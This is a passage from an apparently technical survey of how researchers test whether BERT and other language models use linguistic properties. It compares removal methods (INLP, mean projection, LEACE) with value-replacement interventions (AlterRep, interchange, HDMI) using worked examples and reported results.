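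Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial task with κ = 0.8, by the time the classifier's accuracy started to drop, it depended more on sentence length than it had before any removal. Changing the length then shifted its predicted probability by about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will falsely indicate that a model uses a property. This is a strong objection to relying on the drop in accuracy alone, but Elazar and colleagues also used two controls. The random-direction control would probably not reveal the error, because removing random directions usually does less damage than removing directions that matter for the task. The gold-label control might reveal it, because if INLP had destroyed all the task information and κ were 0.8, restoring the property's labels could bring accuracy back only to about 80%.

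The theory assumes that vectors divide neatly into two parts and that a linear probe can predict a property perfectly, and neither is true of BERT. But an imperfect probe is even more likely to use correlated features, since they can raise its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a classifier start using a property it didn't use before. This check is difficult for parts of speech in BERT, because nobody has a version of BERT that is known not to use them.

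### Removal by further training

Researchers can also try to protect correlated information explicitly. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, do this by continuing BERT's training. In their main example, a classifier judges whether a news article is positive or negative, and they want to know how much it relies on adjectives. The politician in the article is a correlated feature, because writers use different adjectives for different politicians. They therefore train BERT to forget adjectives and remember the politician:

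L = L_words + L_next + L_keep − λ L_forget

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. L_keep is the loss for identifying the politician's political orientation. L_forget is the loss of a classifier that predicts whether a hidden word is an adjective. Because L_forget is subtracted, training lowers the total loss by making that classifier fail, and λ sets the weight of this term.

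The researchers then compare a classifier built on the original BERT with one built on the retrained copy. If a text's probabilities for three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They average this over all test texts.

CausaLM compares its estimates with the effect of editing the text itself, a check that amnesic probing on BERT did not include. The researchers deleted adjectives from product and film reviews, so that *It's a lovely table* became *It's a table*, and measured how the classifier's answers changed. They report that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it doesn't protect correlated features.

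But further training can alter all of BERT's parameters. The new classifier is also trained only after the property is removed, so it can learn to rely on other features. The comparison therefore shows how well a classifier can perform without the property, which may differ from how much the original classifier used it. The method also protects correlated features only if the researchers thought to include them.

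Training against a classifier may not remove the property either. When Kumar and colleagues tried this method on the contradiction task, the model still relied on negation words, though less than before. On the two tweet tasks, the model's reliance on the property did not fall significantly. These results don't apply directly to CausaLM, which trains the model to forget the property separately from training it on the main task, so that the two don't conflict.

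### Mean projection

Support vector machines can pick up correlated features because a few examples near the boundary determine the direction they find. Mean projection uses every example instead. For a property with two values, it takes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes,

w = μ₁ − μ₂

and projects out that direction. In the example with teachers and builders, w points in the direction (1, 7), much closer to the gender axis than INLP's (1, 1). The women's vectors become (0.84, −0.12), (0.56, −0.08) and (−1.40, 0.20), and the men's are the same with opposite signs. The profession classifier is still right about all six people. Its input has changed somewhat, though, because more of the women than of the men are teachers, so the average difference between women and men includes some information about profession.

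When a property has more than two values, researchers compute one direction for each class i by subtracting the average of all the other classes:

w_i = μ_i − μ_rest

For coarse parts of speech, the noun direction is the average noun vector minus the average vector for everything else, and the directions for the other 11 labels are computed the same way. A single projection then removes all 12 directions.

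In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' GloVe experiment, mean projection needed one projection where INLP needed 10 to 15, and it disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on a few measures, such as how well the vectors match human judgements of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489, compared with 0.373). But mean projection achieved the same improvements when the researchers added some random projections. Part of INLP's effect on the vectors therefore seems to come from removing many directions, regardless of which ones.

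A few extreme vectors can pull a class mean away from most of the vectors in that class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version based on a multidimensional median, which is less affected by extreme vectors but takes too long to compute for vectors of this size.

### LEACE

*LEACE* explains why class means are the right target. It proves that the following three statements are equivalent:

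- No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same prediction.
- All classes have the same mean vector.
- No number in the vector has any covariance with any of the labels.

The theorem covers every convex loss, including those researchers normally use to train linear probes. One direction of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If all the class means are equal, the probe would then receive the same vector every time, so it could not do better than a fixed prediction.

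Many projections make the class means equal, including mean projection. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

where μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

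An example from the paper, in which the property is grammatical number, shows the advantage over mean projection. The first entry of each vector is unrelated to the property, and the second is the first plus or minus 1, depending on the property.

| Property | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
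| Singular | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both make plural and singular indistinguishable. Mean projection sets the second number to zero, while LEACE keeps the part of it that can be predicted from the first. The average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

LEACE also removes few directions, at most one less than the number of labels. In the paper's experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still beat the majority baseline afterwards.

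A further experiment shows that the size of an effect depends on the removal method even when the removal is linearly complete. The researchers removed part-of-speech information before every layer of several newer language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that also guarantees linearly complete removal but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text before any removal, and random removal left it at 0.69. The loss rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. The researchers note that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only SAL.

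### What linear removal leaves behind, and what it must take

Two classes can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose that along some direction three plural words have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three singular words all have 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE would not change them. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 labels five of the six words correctly. This is possible because the theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy is not convex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about rankings. In the example above, the singular word has the higher value in two thirds of the pairs of one singular and one plural word.

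Means can also be equal overall but different within groups. Suppose being plural adds 1 to one coordinate of the vectors for nouns and subtracts 1 from the same coordinate for verbs. If the data contain equally many nouns and verbs, the two effects cancel and LEACE removes nothing. A model that separately encodes whether a word is a noun or a verb could still recover the word's grammatical number by combining that information with the coordinate, and BERT's later layers are non-linear enough to do this.

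An experiment with biographies suggests that something similar happens in practice. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors and measured the gap in how well a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was no longer linearly decodable from the data as a whole.

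The researchers doubt that anyone can remove a property so that no non-linear classifier can detect it, without doing other damage, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Earlier non-linear removal methods, designed against one family of classifiers, did not work well against others.

Completely removing a property's linear information also necessarily removes some information correlated with it. If the removal gives determiners and other words the same average vector, they have the same average value along every direction, including any direction that encodes word frequency. Determiners are much more frequent than most words, so the removal erases that average difference too. Mean projection and LEACE avoid much of INLP's unnecessary damage, but they cannot show whether BERT was using part of speech or a linear feature correlated with it.

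*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that keeps the covariance between the vectors and the main task's labels. SPLINCE is useful for removing gender from a profession classifier. It suits amnesic probing less well, because amnesic probing aims to find out how much of the task-relevant information depends on the property.

### The 2025 re-run of amnesic probing

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiments for dependency labels and the two sets of parts of speech, using INLP, mean projection and LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent for visible words. The first number in each cell is the accuracy after removing the property, and the second is after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before removal was 94.12%.

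| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, re-run | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so the INLP re-run gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. But the comparison was uneven because INLP's directions overlap. For fine parts of speech, removing its 765 directions eliminated only 617 independent dimensions, while removing 765 random directions eliminates nearly all 768.

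Mean projection and LEACE nominally removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point each time, so general damage no longer explains the drops. Both methods also removed the properties about as well as INLP did. After mean projection, a probe for coarse parts of speech scored 24.06%, compared with 33.91% after INLP and a majority baseline of 31.76%. For the other two properties, probes scored about 3 points above the majority baseline after either of the newer methods.

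When the researchers restored the correct labels and retrained the output layer, both newer methods returned to between 96.6% and 96.8% accuracy for all three properties, close to the 97% or 98% expected of full recovery. With INLP, accuracy reached 87.06% for dependency labels and 92.23% for fine parts of speech. Some of the recovery may be due to the retraining itself, and repeating the retraining without the labels would show how much the labels contributed.

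The results for hidden words, where BERT's original accuracy was 56.98%, follow the same pattern.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 4.67 / 4.67 | 6.01 / 24.69 | 33.28 / 54.55 |
| INLP, re-run | 16.96 / 9.24 | 13.94 / 4.67 | 33.29 / 54.29 |
| Mean projection | 44.61 / 56.70 | 34.20 / 56.69 | 48.56 / 56.87 |
| LEACE | 48.20 / 56.54 | 37.60 / 56.58 | 50.44 / 56.74 |

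With mean projection, restoring fine gold labels gives higher accuracy (66.95%) than restoring coarse ones (65.09%), as one would expect. In the original study, the fine labels had led to lower accuracy than the coarse ones.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, although they say that other runs gave similar results. Removing coarse parts of speech with INLP lowered performance by 32.2 points in the original study but by 21.2 in the re-run, so part of the improvement over the original figures may be due to chance variation between INLP runs.

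### Which of the original conclusions hold

All three methods support the conclusion that BERT's predictions depend on information removed along with coarse parts of speech, for both visible and hidden words. But the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. For visible words, the drop shrinks from 32.2 points to 7.3 with mean projection and 3.9 with LEACE. For hidden words, it shrinks from 23.7 points to 8.4 and 6.5, respectively.

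The case for dependency labels is now stronger, even though the measured effect is smaller. The original experiment found no difference from random removal on hidden words. Mean projection and LEACE now lower accuracy on those words by 12.4 and 8.8 points, compared with less than half a point for random removal. Removing fine parts of speech has the largest effect of the three properties, but it also removes the most directions, so the effects still don't fairly rank the properties by importance.

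Elazar and colleagues found that removing coarse parts of speech harmed particles, conjunctions and determiners most. In the re-run, determiners lost 67.65 points with both newer methods, and conjunctions lost 80 with mean projection and 60 with LEACE. Particles lost 44.44 points with INLP but nothing with either newer method, so their original drop may have been collateral damage. The newer methods barely affected nouns and verbs, apart from a 5-point loss for nouns with mean projection. But some of these categories were tiny. The percentages for numerals, for example, would fit a sample of nine words.

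Nobody has tested the newer methods on named entities or phrase boundaries, because Elazar and colleagues could not share the data. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little from such tests because, they said, INLP had given no clear results for these properties. INLP's results were unclear for phrase boundaries, but removing named-entity information with it lowered accuracy on visible words by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for random removal. A test with LEACE could show how much of that drop came from removing other information as well.

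The finding that BERT's last layer encodes phrase starts without using them to predict visible words is less vulnerable to the problem of removing too much. INLP tends to do this, which makes a property look more important than it is, yet removing phrase starts did not lower accuracy at all. A more precise method would be unlikely to find a large effect. When words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. These small drops are more doubtful, since the loss of other information could account for all of them.

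## Changing a property's value instead of removing it

A researcher can switch a property to another value, run the remaining layers as usual and check whether BERT's predictions change as the new value requires. This is a more precise test than removal, because losing unrelated information can make BERT's predictions worse but is unlikely to make BERT consistently choose the verb form that would suit a different subject.

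Suppose BERT fills the gap in *The skater ___ happy* and gives *is* 95% of the combined probability of *is* and *are*. If BERT uses an encoding of grammatical number at the gap, removing that encoding should lower the share towards 50%, but many kinds of general damage could do the same. Switching the encoding from singular to plural should push the share below 50%, making *are* more likely than *is*. General damage might do this in a few sentences, but it would not systematically make plural verbs more likely after singular subjects and singular verbs more likely after plural ones.

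In an early experiment of this kind, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict grammatical number from the vectors of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They then adjusted the vectors using the probe's gradient, which gives the direction of change that most improves the probe's answer. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* that this changed the network's behaviour and improved its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov also replaced one value with another, moving individual neurons in BERT from their average for one tense to their average for another.

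### How AlterRep works

Ravfogel and colleagues developed a replacement method called AlterRep, which builds on INLP. Each of INLP's linear probes supplies one direction w for the property, and these directions are at right angles to each other. They divide a vector h into two parts:

h = h_N + Σ_w h_w

Here h_w is the part of h that lies along w, and h_N is everything the probes don't respond to, which is the vector INLP would leave after a removal. AlterRep keeps h_N and puts the other part back with new signs. For a property with two values, plus and minus, it produces two vectors:

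h⁺ = h_N + α Σ_w s_w h_w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ_w s_w h_w

where s_w is 1 if the probe's score w · h is positive and −1 if it is negative. As a result, every probe gives h⁺ a positive score and h⁻ a negative one. The number α sets the strength of the change. With α = 1, AlterRep either leaves the part along w as it was or replaces it with its mirror image.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a single probe with w = (3, 4) gives positive scores to words inside a certain kind of clause. A masked verb outside such a clause has the vector (−2, −1), which scores −10. The part of this vector along w is (−10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it leaves h_N = (−0.8, 0.6).

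| Vector | With α = 1 | Score | With α = 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h⁻, outside the clause | (−2, −1) | −10 | (−5.6, −5.8) | −40 |
| h_N, property removed | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| h⁺, inside the clause | (0.4, 2.2) | 10 | (4, 7) | 40 |

The main experiments used eight directions and α = 4. With this α, even h⁻ differs from the original vector, although the verb was already outside the clause.

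### Relative clauses and verb agreement

In *The skater the officers love ___ happy*, the words *the officers love* form a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. The missing verb is outside this clause, so it must be *is*, to agree with *skater*. If BERT treated the gap as part of the clause, it should instead give a higher probability to *are*, which agrees with *officers*. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore predicted that h⁺ at the gap would make errors more likely and h⁻ would make them less likely.

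The researchers changed whether a word was inside or outside a relative clause and measured the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The test would fail if the probes had learned grammatical number instead, so they put all verbs in the probes' training sentences in the past tense, which rarely shows number in English. They also used matched sentences, such as *My cousin that liked the book hated movies* and *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*. The word *book* is inside a relative clause only in the first, so the probes could not succeed by recognising words.

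They measured errors by the share of probability that goes to the wrong verb:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

When the two nouns differed in number, BERT-base's average error probability was 8% before any intervention. The researchers then changed the masked verb's vector at one layer at a time. The table gives the largest changes, averaged over five types of relative clause.

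| Sentences and intervention | Predicted change | Largest change in error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ in number, h⁺ | Increase | 14 points up, at layer 7 |
| Nouns differ in number, h⁻ | Decrease | 2 points down, at layer 6 |
| Only sentences that BERT originally got wrong, h⁻ | Decrease | 16 points down, at layer 6 |
| Nouns have the same number, or no relative clause | None | No significant change |

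The direction of these changes is not decisive, because general damage that pushed every choice towards 50% would also increase errors where BERT had been right and reduce them where it had been wrong. An increase of 14 points brings the error probability to about 22%, so BERT still usually preferred the right verb.

The controls make this explanation unlikely. Damage should also have caused errors in sentences where both nouns have the same number, but AlterRep caused no significant change there. Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the intervention with ten sets of random directions, which produced only very small changes that didn't fit the predictions. With these controls, the result is good evidence that BERT-base uses information about relative clauses for agreement.

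The effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although a probe could detect whether a word was in a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the starting vectors. The researchers took this as a further sign that good probing results don't imply that a model uses the information. They also warned that a lack of effect is harder to interpret than an effect, because AlterRep is linear and BERT's later layers are not. In the highest layers, the verb form may also already be determined, so changing the clause information there would be too late to affect it.

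Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others. For example, directions learned from clauses like *that the employee welcomed* might be applied to a sentence with a clause like *welcomed by the employee*. The effects were smaller than when the types matched, so BERT seems to represent relative clauses partly in a shared way and partly in ways specific to each type.

BERT-large gave similar results in layers 12 to 17 of its 24. Three smaller versions have four or eight layers. At one or two layers in each, h⁺ increased errors by more than random directions did, but h⁻ didn't reduce them. The researchers found no such layer in the smallest version, which has two.

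### Changing the reading of an ambiguous sentence

The structural probe gave evidence that syntax trees can be decoded from BERT, but not that BERT uses them. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether it does in *What if This Modified That?*, using sentences that have two possible trees. They altered BERT's vectors to match each tree and checked whether the predicted word changed to fit that reading.

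One type of ambiguity involves *and*. In *The guests saw the cook and the waiter ___ angry*, the guests may have seen that both people were angry, which requires a plural verb. Or they may have seen only the cook, while the waiter was angry, which requires a singular verb. The second type appears in *While the guests ate the soup ___ cooled*. If *the soup* is the object of *ate*, the gap needs a subject such as *it*. If *the soup* is the subject of *cooled*, an adverb such as *slowly* fits.

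The researchers trained probes to predict either the distances between words in the tree or the depth of each word. They then followed a probe's gradient to change the vectors until the vectors encoded the chosen tree. Changes made with distance probes consistently shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and probes with several layers worked better than a linear one. Changes made with the depth probe did not shift the predictions consistently.

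In the sentences with *and*, using a three-layer distance probe to change the vectors towards the plural reading significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, this change raised the probability more than changing the vectors towards the singular reading did. (The layer numbers imply a model the size of BERT-large.) This comparison helps rule out general damage as the explanation, because both changes came from the same procedure and damage should have affected them similarly.

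A three-layer probe can respond to many features of a vector, so some of the effect might come from changing number directly rather than from changing the tree. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the second type of sentence showed similar effects on adverbs, where number doesn't decide the answer. The study is therefore more direct evidence that BERT uses syntactic structure than any score for recovered trees, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the linear geometry that Hewitt and Manning found.

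### Which encodings of number BERT uses

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed information about number rather than changing its value, but they chose a behaviour that depends directly on number. In a sentence such as *The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies*, BERT cannot reliably choose between *goes* and *go* without that information.

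"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" applied INLP to BERT-base on sentences from Wikipedia, with separate probes for nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs and a mixture of nouns and verbs. It concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, and that it uses different directions for nouns and verbs. Probing alone would have suggested a shared encoding, because a single linear probe trained on the mixture removed nearly all uncertainty about number for both. One probe can therefore decode a property from two kinds of word even if the model uses a different encoding for each.

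Lasri and colleagues also traced how information about grammatical number gets from the noun to its verb. They placed this transfer between layers 3 and 8 and concluded that most of the information passes through other words in the sentence.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020) found that a probe can decode the subject's number from the last-layer vector of any word in a simple sentence. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) tested whether BERT uses the number information in all of these words. They generated 6,000 sentences such as *This short boy definitely admires the firefighter*, about half with plural subjects. Using a separate linear probe for each word and layer, they could decode the subject's number from every word at most layers, even from the object, *firefighter*.

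They then masked the verb and changed one word's vector at one layer. They used two kinds of replacement. Reflection moves the vector h to its mirror image on the other side of the probe's decision boundary:

h′ = h − 2 ((w · h + b) / (w · w)) w

This is close to AlterRep with a single direction and α = 1. Interchange replaces the vector of *firefighter*, for example, with the vector of the same word in *These short boys definitely ___ the firefighter*. It doesn't use a probe.

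The researchers measured the total probability that BERT gave to present-tense verbs in the wrong number. Without any intervention, this was about zero, while correctly agreeing verbs received 80%. (The rest went to other words, such as conjunctions.)

| Word whose vector changed | Effect of interchange | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| *boy* (the subject) | Strong, in early layers | Almost none |
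| *This* | Slightly weaker, in the same layers | Present, but weaker |
| The masked verb | Strong, in later layers | Present, but weaker |
| *short*, *the*, *firefighter* | None | None |

Applying interchange to the adverb *definitely* raised the probability of wrong verbs to about 5% at layers 9 and 10. Hanna and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the number information in the subject and in words that agree with it, but not the copies of it elsewhere in the sentence.

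The difference between the two methods is greatest for the subject. Interchange had a strong effect, so BERT depends on something in the subject's vector that changes with number. Reflection may have had a weaker effect because the probe found a different encoding from the one BERT uses, or because reflection worked badly for subjects that BERT's tokenizer splits into several pieces. If the researchers had used only reflection, they might have wrongly concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number.

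The lack of any effect from *short* and *firefighter* is more convincing because interchange doesn't depend on finding the right direction. But changing one word at a time can miss information that BERT gets from several words together. If four words indicate a singular subject and only one is changed, BERT can still use the other three. This could explain why Lasri and colleagues found that most number information travels through other words, whereas Hanna and colleagues found little effect from changing them individually. The two studies also used very different sentences. Changing several of these words at once would help settle the question.

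Hanna and colleagues also found that none of three probing measures (accuracy, V-information and description length) could identify the words whose vectors BERT uses. Description length separated agreeing words from the rest in the earliest layers, because *boy* and *this* show their number directly, but the vector of the masked verb, which BERT uses, didn't stand out. The results were similar for RoBERTa and for distilled models, which are smaller copies trained to imitate a larger one. Ravichander and colleagues had found that smaller networks retained less unneeded information, but the distilled models still retained some.

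### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure how fully a removal or replacement changes the intended property and how well it preserves other properties. They train validation probes that are not used in the intervention, then compare the probes' predictions before and after it.

Their measures use the total variation distance δ between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities P̂ for the target property are to the intended ones, P*. After a perfect replacement, the probe should give the new value a probability of 1. After a perfect removal, it should give all k values the same probability. The formulas are

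completeness of a replacement = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P*)

The factor in the second formula makes the scores run from 0 to 1. Intervention selectivity measures how little the probabilities for another property change:

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

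reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose a researcher changes the subject's number from plural to singular in *The letters from Paris ___ late*. The validation probe then assigns a probability of 0.9 to singular and 0.1 to plural. The distance from the intended probabilities of 1 and 0 is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9.

The grammatical number of *Paris* should stay the same. If the number probe gave singular 0.8 and plural 0.2 before the intervention, and gives 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82.

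Suppose the subject's probe instead gives 0.7 and 0.3 after a removal. The distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. With the same selectivity, reliability is 0.67.

### How removal and replacement compare

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on the masked verb in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. The target property was the subject's number, and the other property was the number of a noun between the subject and the verb, like *Paris* above. They trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

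The two removal methods were INLP and RLACE. RLACE searches for the directions whose removal most hinders a linear classifier. Three of the replacement methods follow the gradient of a non-linear probe. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several such procedures. The table gives each method's last-layer scores at its most reliable settings.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
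|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The removal methods disturbed the other noun's number least, but they scored poorly on completeness. AlterRep used the same probes as INLP, yet it scored far higher on completeness and only slightly lower on selectivity. Canby and colleagues concluded that removal may not be an effective way to study what information a model uses.

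INLP's score is low partly because of how completeness is defined. The validation probes were not trained on altered vectors, so their output may be arbitrary for a vector without number information. If a probe gave singular a probability of 0.95 for every vector after a removal, its output would contain no information about the original number, yet completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. The same removal might be perfect by the standard used in the work on LEACE, which is whether a newly trained probe can recover the property.

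Canby and colleagues defend their standard by pointing out that BERT isn't trained further on the altered vectors either. If its later layers treat a vector without number information as singular, BERT will choose singular verbs rather than be undecided between the two forms, and the removal will seem to cause errors only in sentences with plural subjects. This is a good reason to measure how a fixed classifier responds, but a low score doesn't establish that the property is still present. Canby and colleagues also did not test mean projection or LEACE, so their results for INLP and RLACE may not extend to these newer removal methods.

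BERT's choices more directly support the view that AlterRep replaced the value. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time before any intervention, and AlterRep lowered this almost to zero at most strengths. If AlterRep had destroyed the information, BERT would have been correct about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that BERT consistently chose the form for the other number. This is not very surprising at the last layer, because the masked verb's vector goes straight to the output layer and has to distinguish *arrive* from *arrives*.

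Accuracy is less useful for judging the gradient methods. They could reduce the accuracy of BERT's choices as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable settings. At those strengths, they also changed the other noun's number more. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that an intervention was precise.

Gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in earlier layers. If it also encodes relative clauses less linearly there, AlterRep's failure to affect agreement in the first four layers is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use clause information in those layers.

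### Replacement without a probe

AlterRep and the gradient methods can fail because the probe has learned a different encoding from the one the model uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this by deriving the intervention from the model's own output layer. Their method, HDMI, increases the difference between the scores of two words:

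margin = e_target · h − e_source · h

To change the subject from singular to plural, HDMI might use *is* as the source and *are* as the target. At the last layer, the margin increases fastest in the direction e_target − e_source, so HDMI repeatedly adds a small multiple of this difference to h. At earlier layers, it computes the direction by backpropagating the margin's gradient.

Raising only the target's score would be less effective. If e_is were exactly twice e_are, adding e_are to h would raise the score of *is* twice as much as that of *are*. In the experiment on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, raising only the target's score gave a completeness of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for the full margin, and almost the same selectivity.

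Khorasani and colleagues used the same Wikipedia dataset and scoring method as Canby and colleagues, but tested Llama 3 and the 70-million-parameter Pythia instead of BERT. HDMI's reliability was 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia, while AlterRep's was 0.77 and 0.49. On CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs for many grammatical phenomena, HDMI was usually the best method or close to it. Exceptions included one test of filler-gap dependencies on Llama, where HDMI scored 0.63 and FGSM 0.96.

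Some of the CausalGym scores are probably too high. The interventions were supposed to leave the type of preposition near the verb unchanged, and in several tests every method had a selectivity of 1.00 on both models. If few of the sentences in those tests contain a preposition, the interventions had little to disturb.

HDMI also differs from AlterRep in what it can show. It chooses its direction to make *are* more likely relative to *is*, so that increase cannot be evidence that the model uses number. However, a validation probe that had no role in choosing the direction detects the new number after the intervention. This suggests that in these models the direction that changes the verb overlaps with one that encodes number. To show that a property affects the output, a researcher still has to choose the intervention without reference to the output it is supposed to explain.

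### Vectors that no sentence produces

During training, BERT's later layers receive only vectors that earlier layers compute from text. An intervention can create a vector unlike any of these, and the model's response to that vector may be poor evidence of how the model processes sentences. For instance, Khorasani and colleagues report that feeding a language model averages of word vectors instead of the vectors for single words quickly makes the text it generates incoherent, even with no other intervention.

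The objection seems to apply most strongly to removal. Canby and colleagues point out that changing *boy* from singular to plural corresponds to a real word, *boys*, but no English noun lacks number altogether. They consider this a likely reason that removal methods have low completeness.

Replacement doesn't guarantee natural vectors either. With α = 4, AlterRep makes the part of the vector that the probes respond to four times as large, whichever value it encodes. When Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 6 or α = 8, errors also increased in control sentences that the intervention should not have affected, with a larger increase at 8. They suggest that the altered vectors may have become too different from ordinary ones.

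The same test partly answers this objection. The increase was much smaller in the control sentences than in sentences whose relative clause contained a noun of a different number, and at α = 4 the control sentences showed no significant change. If BERT were merely malfunctioning on unnatural vectors, errors should have appeared in both groups. Researchers can therefore use control sentences to find how strong an intervention can be before it causes general damage.

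The altered vectors might also have a specific effect on BERT that ordinary vectors would not. Interchange addresses this possibility more directly because the new vector comes from a real sentence. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, interchange and reflection had effects at the same layers for the masked verb and for *this*, although reflection's effects were weaker. This agreement makes it unlikely that reflection worked there only because its vectors were unnatural.

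Even interchange creates an unusual combination, since it puts a vector from a sentence about several boys among vectors from a sentence about one boy. It also replaces the whole vector, so the two sentences must differ only in the property under study. Such pairs are easy to write for number but much harder for part of speech, because changing a noun to a verb usually also changes the sentence's meaning and structure.

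## What must be shown before a probe result explains behaviour

A researcher can decode a property from BERT's vectors, remove it, or switch its value, and each experiment supports a different kind of claim. Several authors have proposed standards for matching evidence to claims. They agree that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses the property, but differ on which checks a study needs.

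### Belinkov's recommendations

Belinkov advises researchers to define the model, its task and its training data as carefully as the probe, its task and its data, and to set a lower and an upper bound for the probe's score. The lower bound can come from always guessing the most common label, from static word vectors, or from a network with random weights. For the upper bound, researchers have used human accuracy, the best published system, or a separate model trained to predict the property directly from the text. A score of 87.8% would be impressive if a random network scored 60% and the best dedicated system 89%, but not if they scored 86% and 98%.

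The other checks depend on the research question. Control tasks suit properties of words, while control datasets, in which the property never varies, suit properties of sentences. Researchers studying how easy a property is to extract should also measure the probe's complexity, for example by description length. Those testing whether the model uses the property need an intervention. Belinkov also suggests using, where possible, methods without a trained probe, such as reading attention weights, because they avoid the question of what the probe itself has learned.

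Belinkov doesn't think every study must run every check. This is reasonable, since a study that only tests whether a property can be extracted from a model's representations doesn't need an intervention, but its conclusions must be limited to what it tested. He also notes that results apply to the trained models in a study and not to their architectures, because models with different architectures usually differ in their training data too.

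### Harding's criteria for representation

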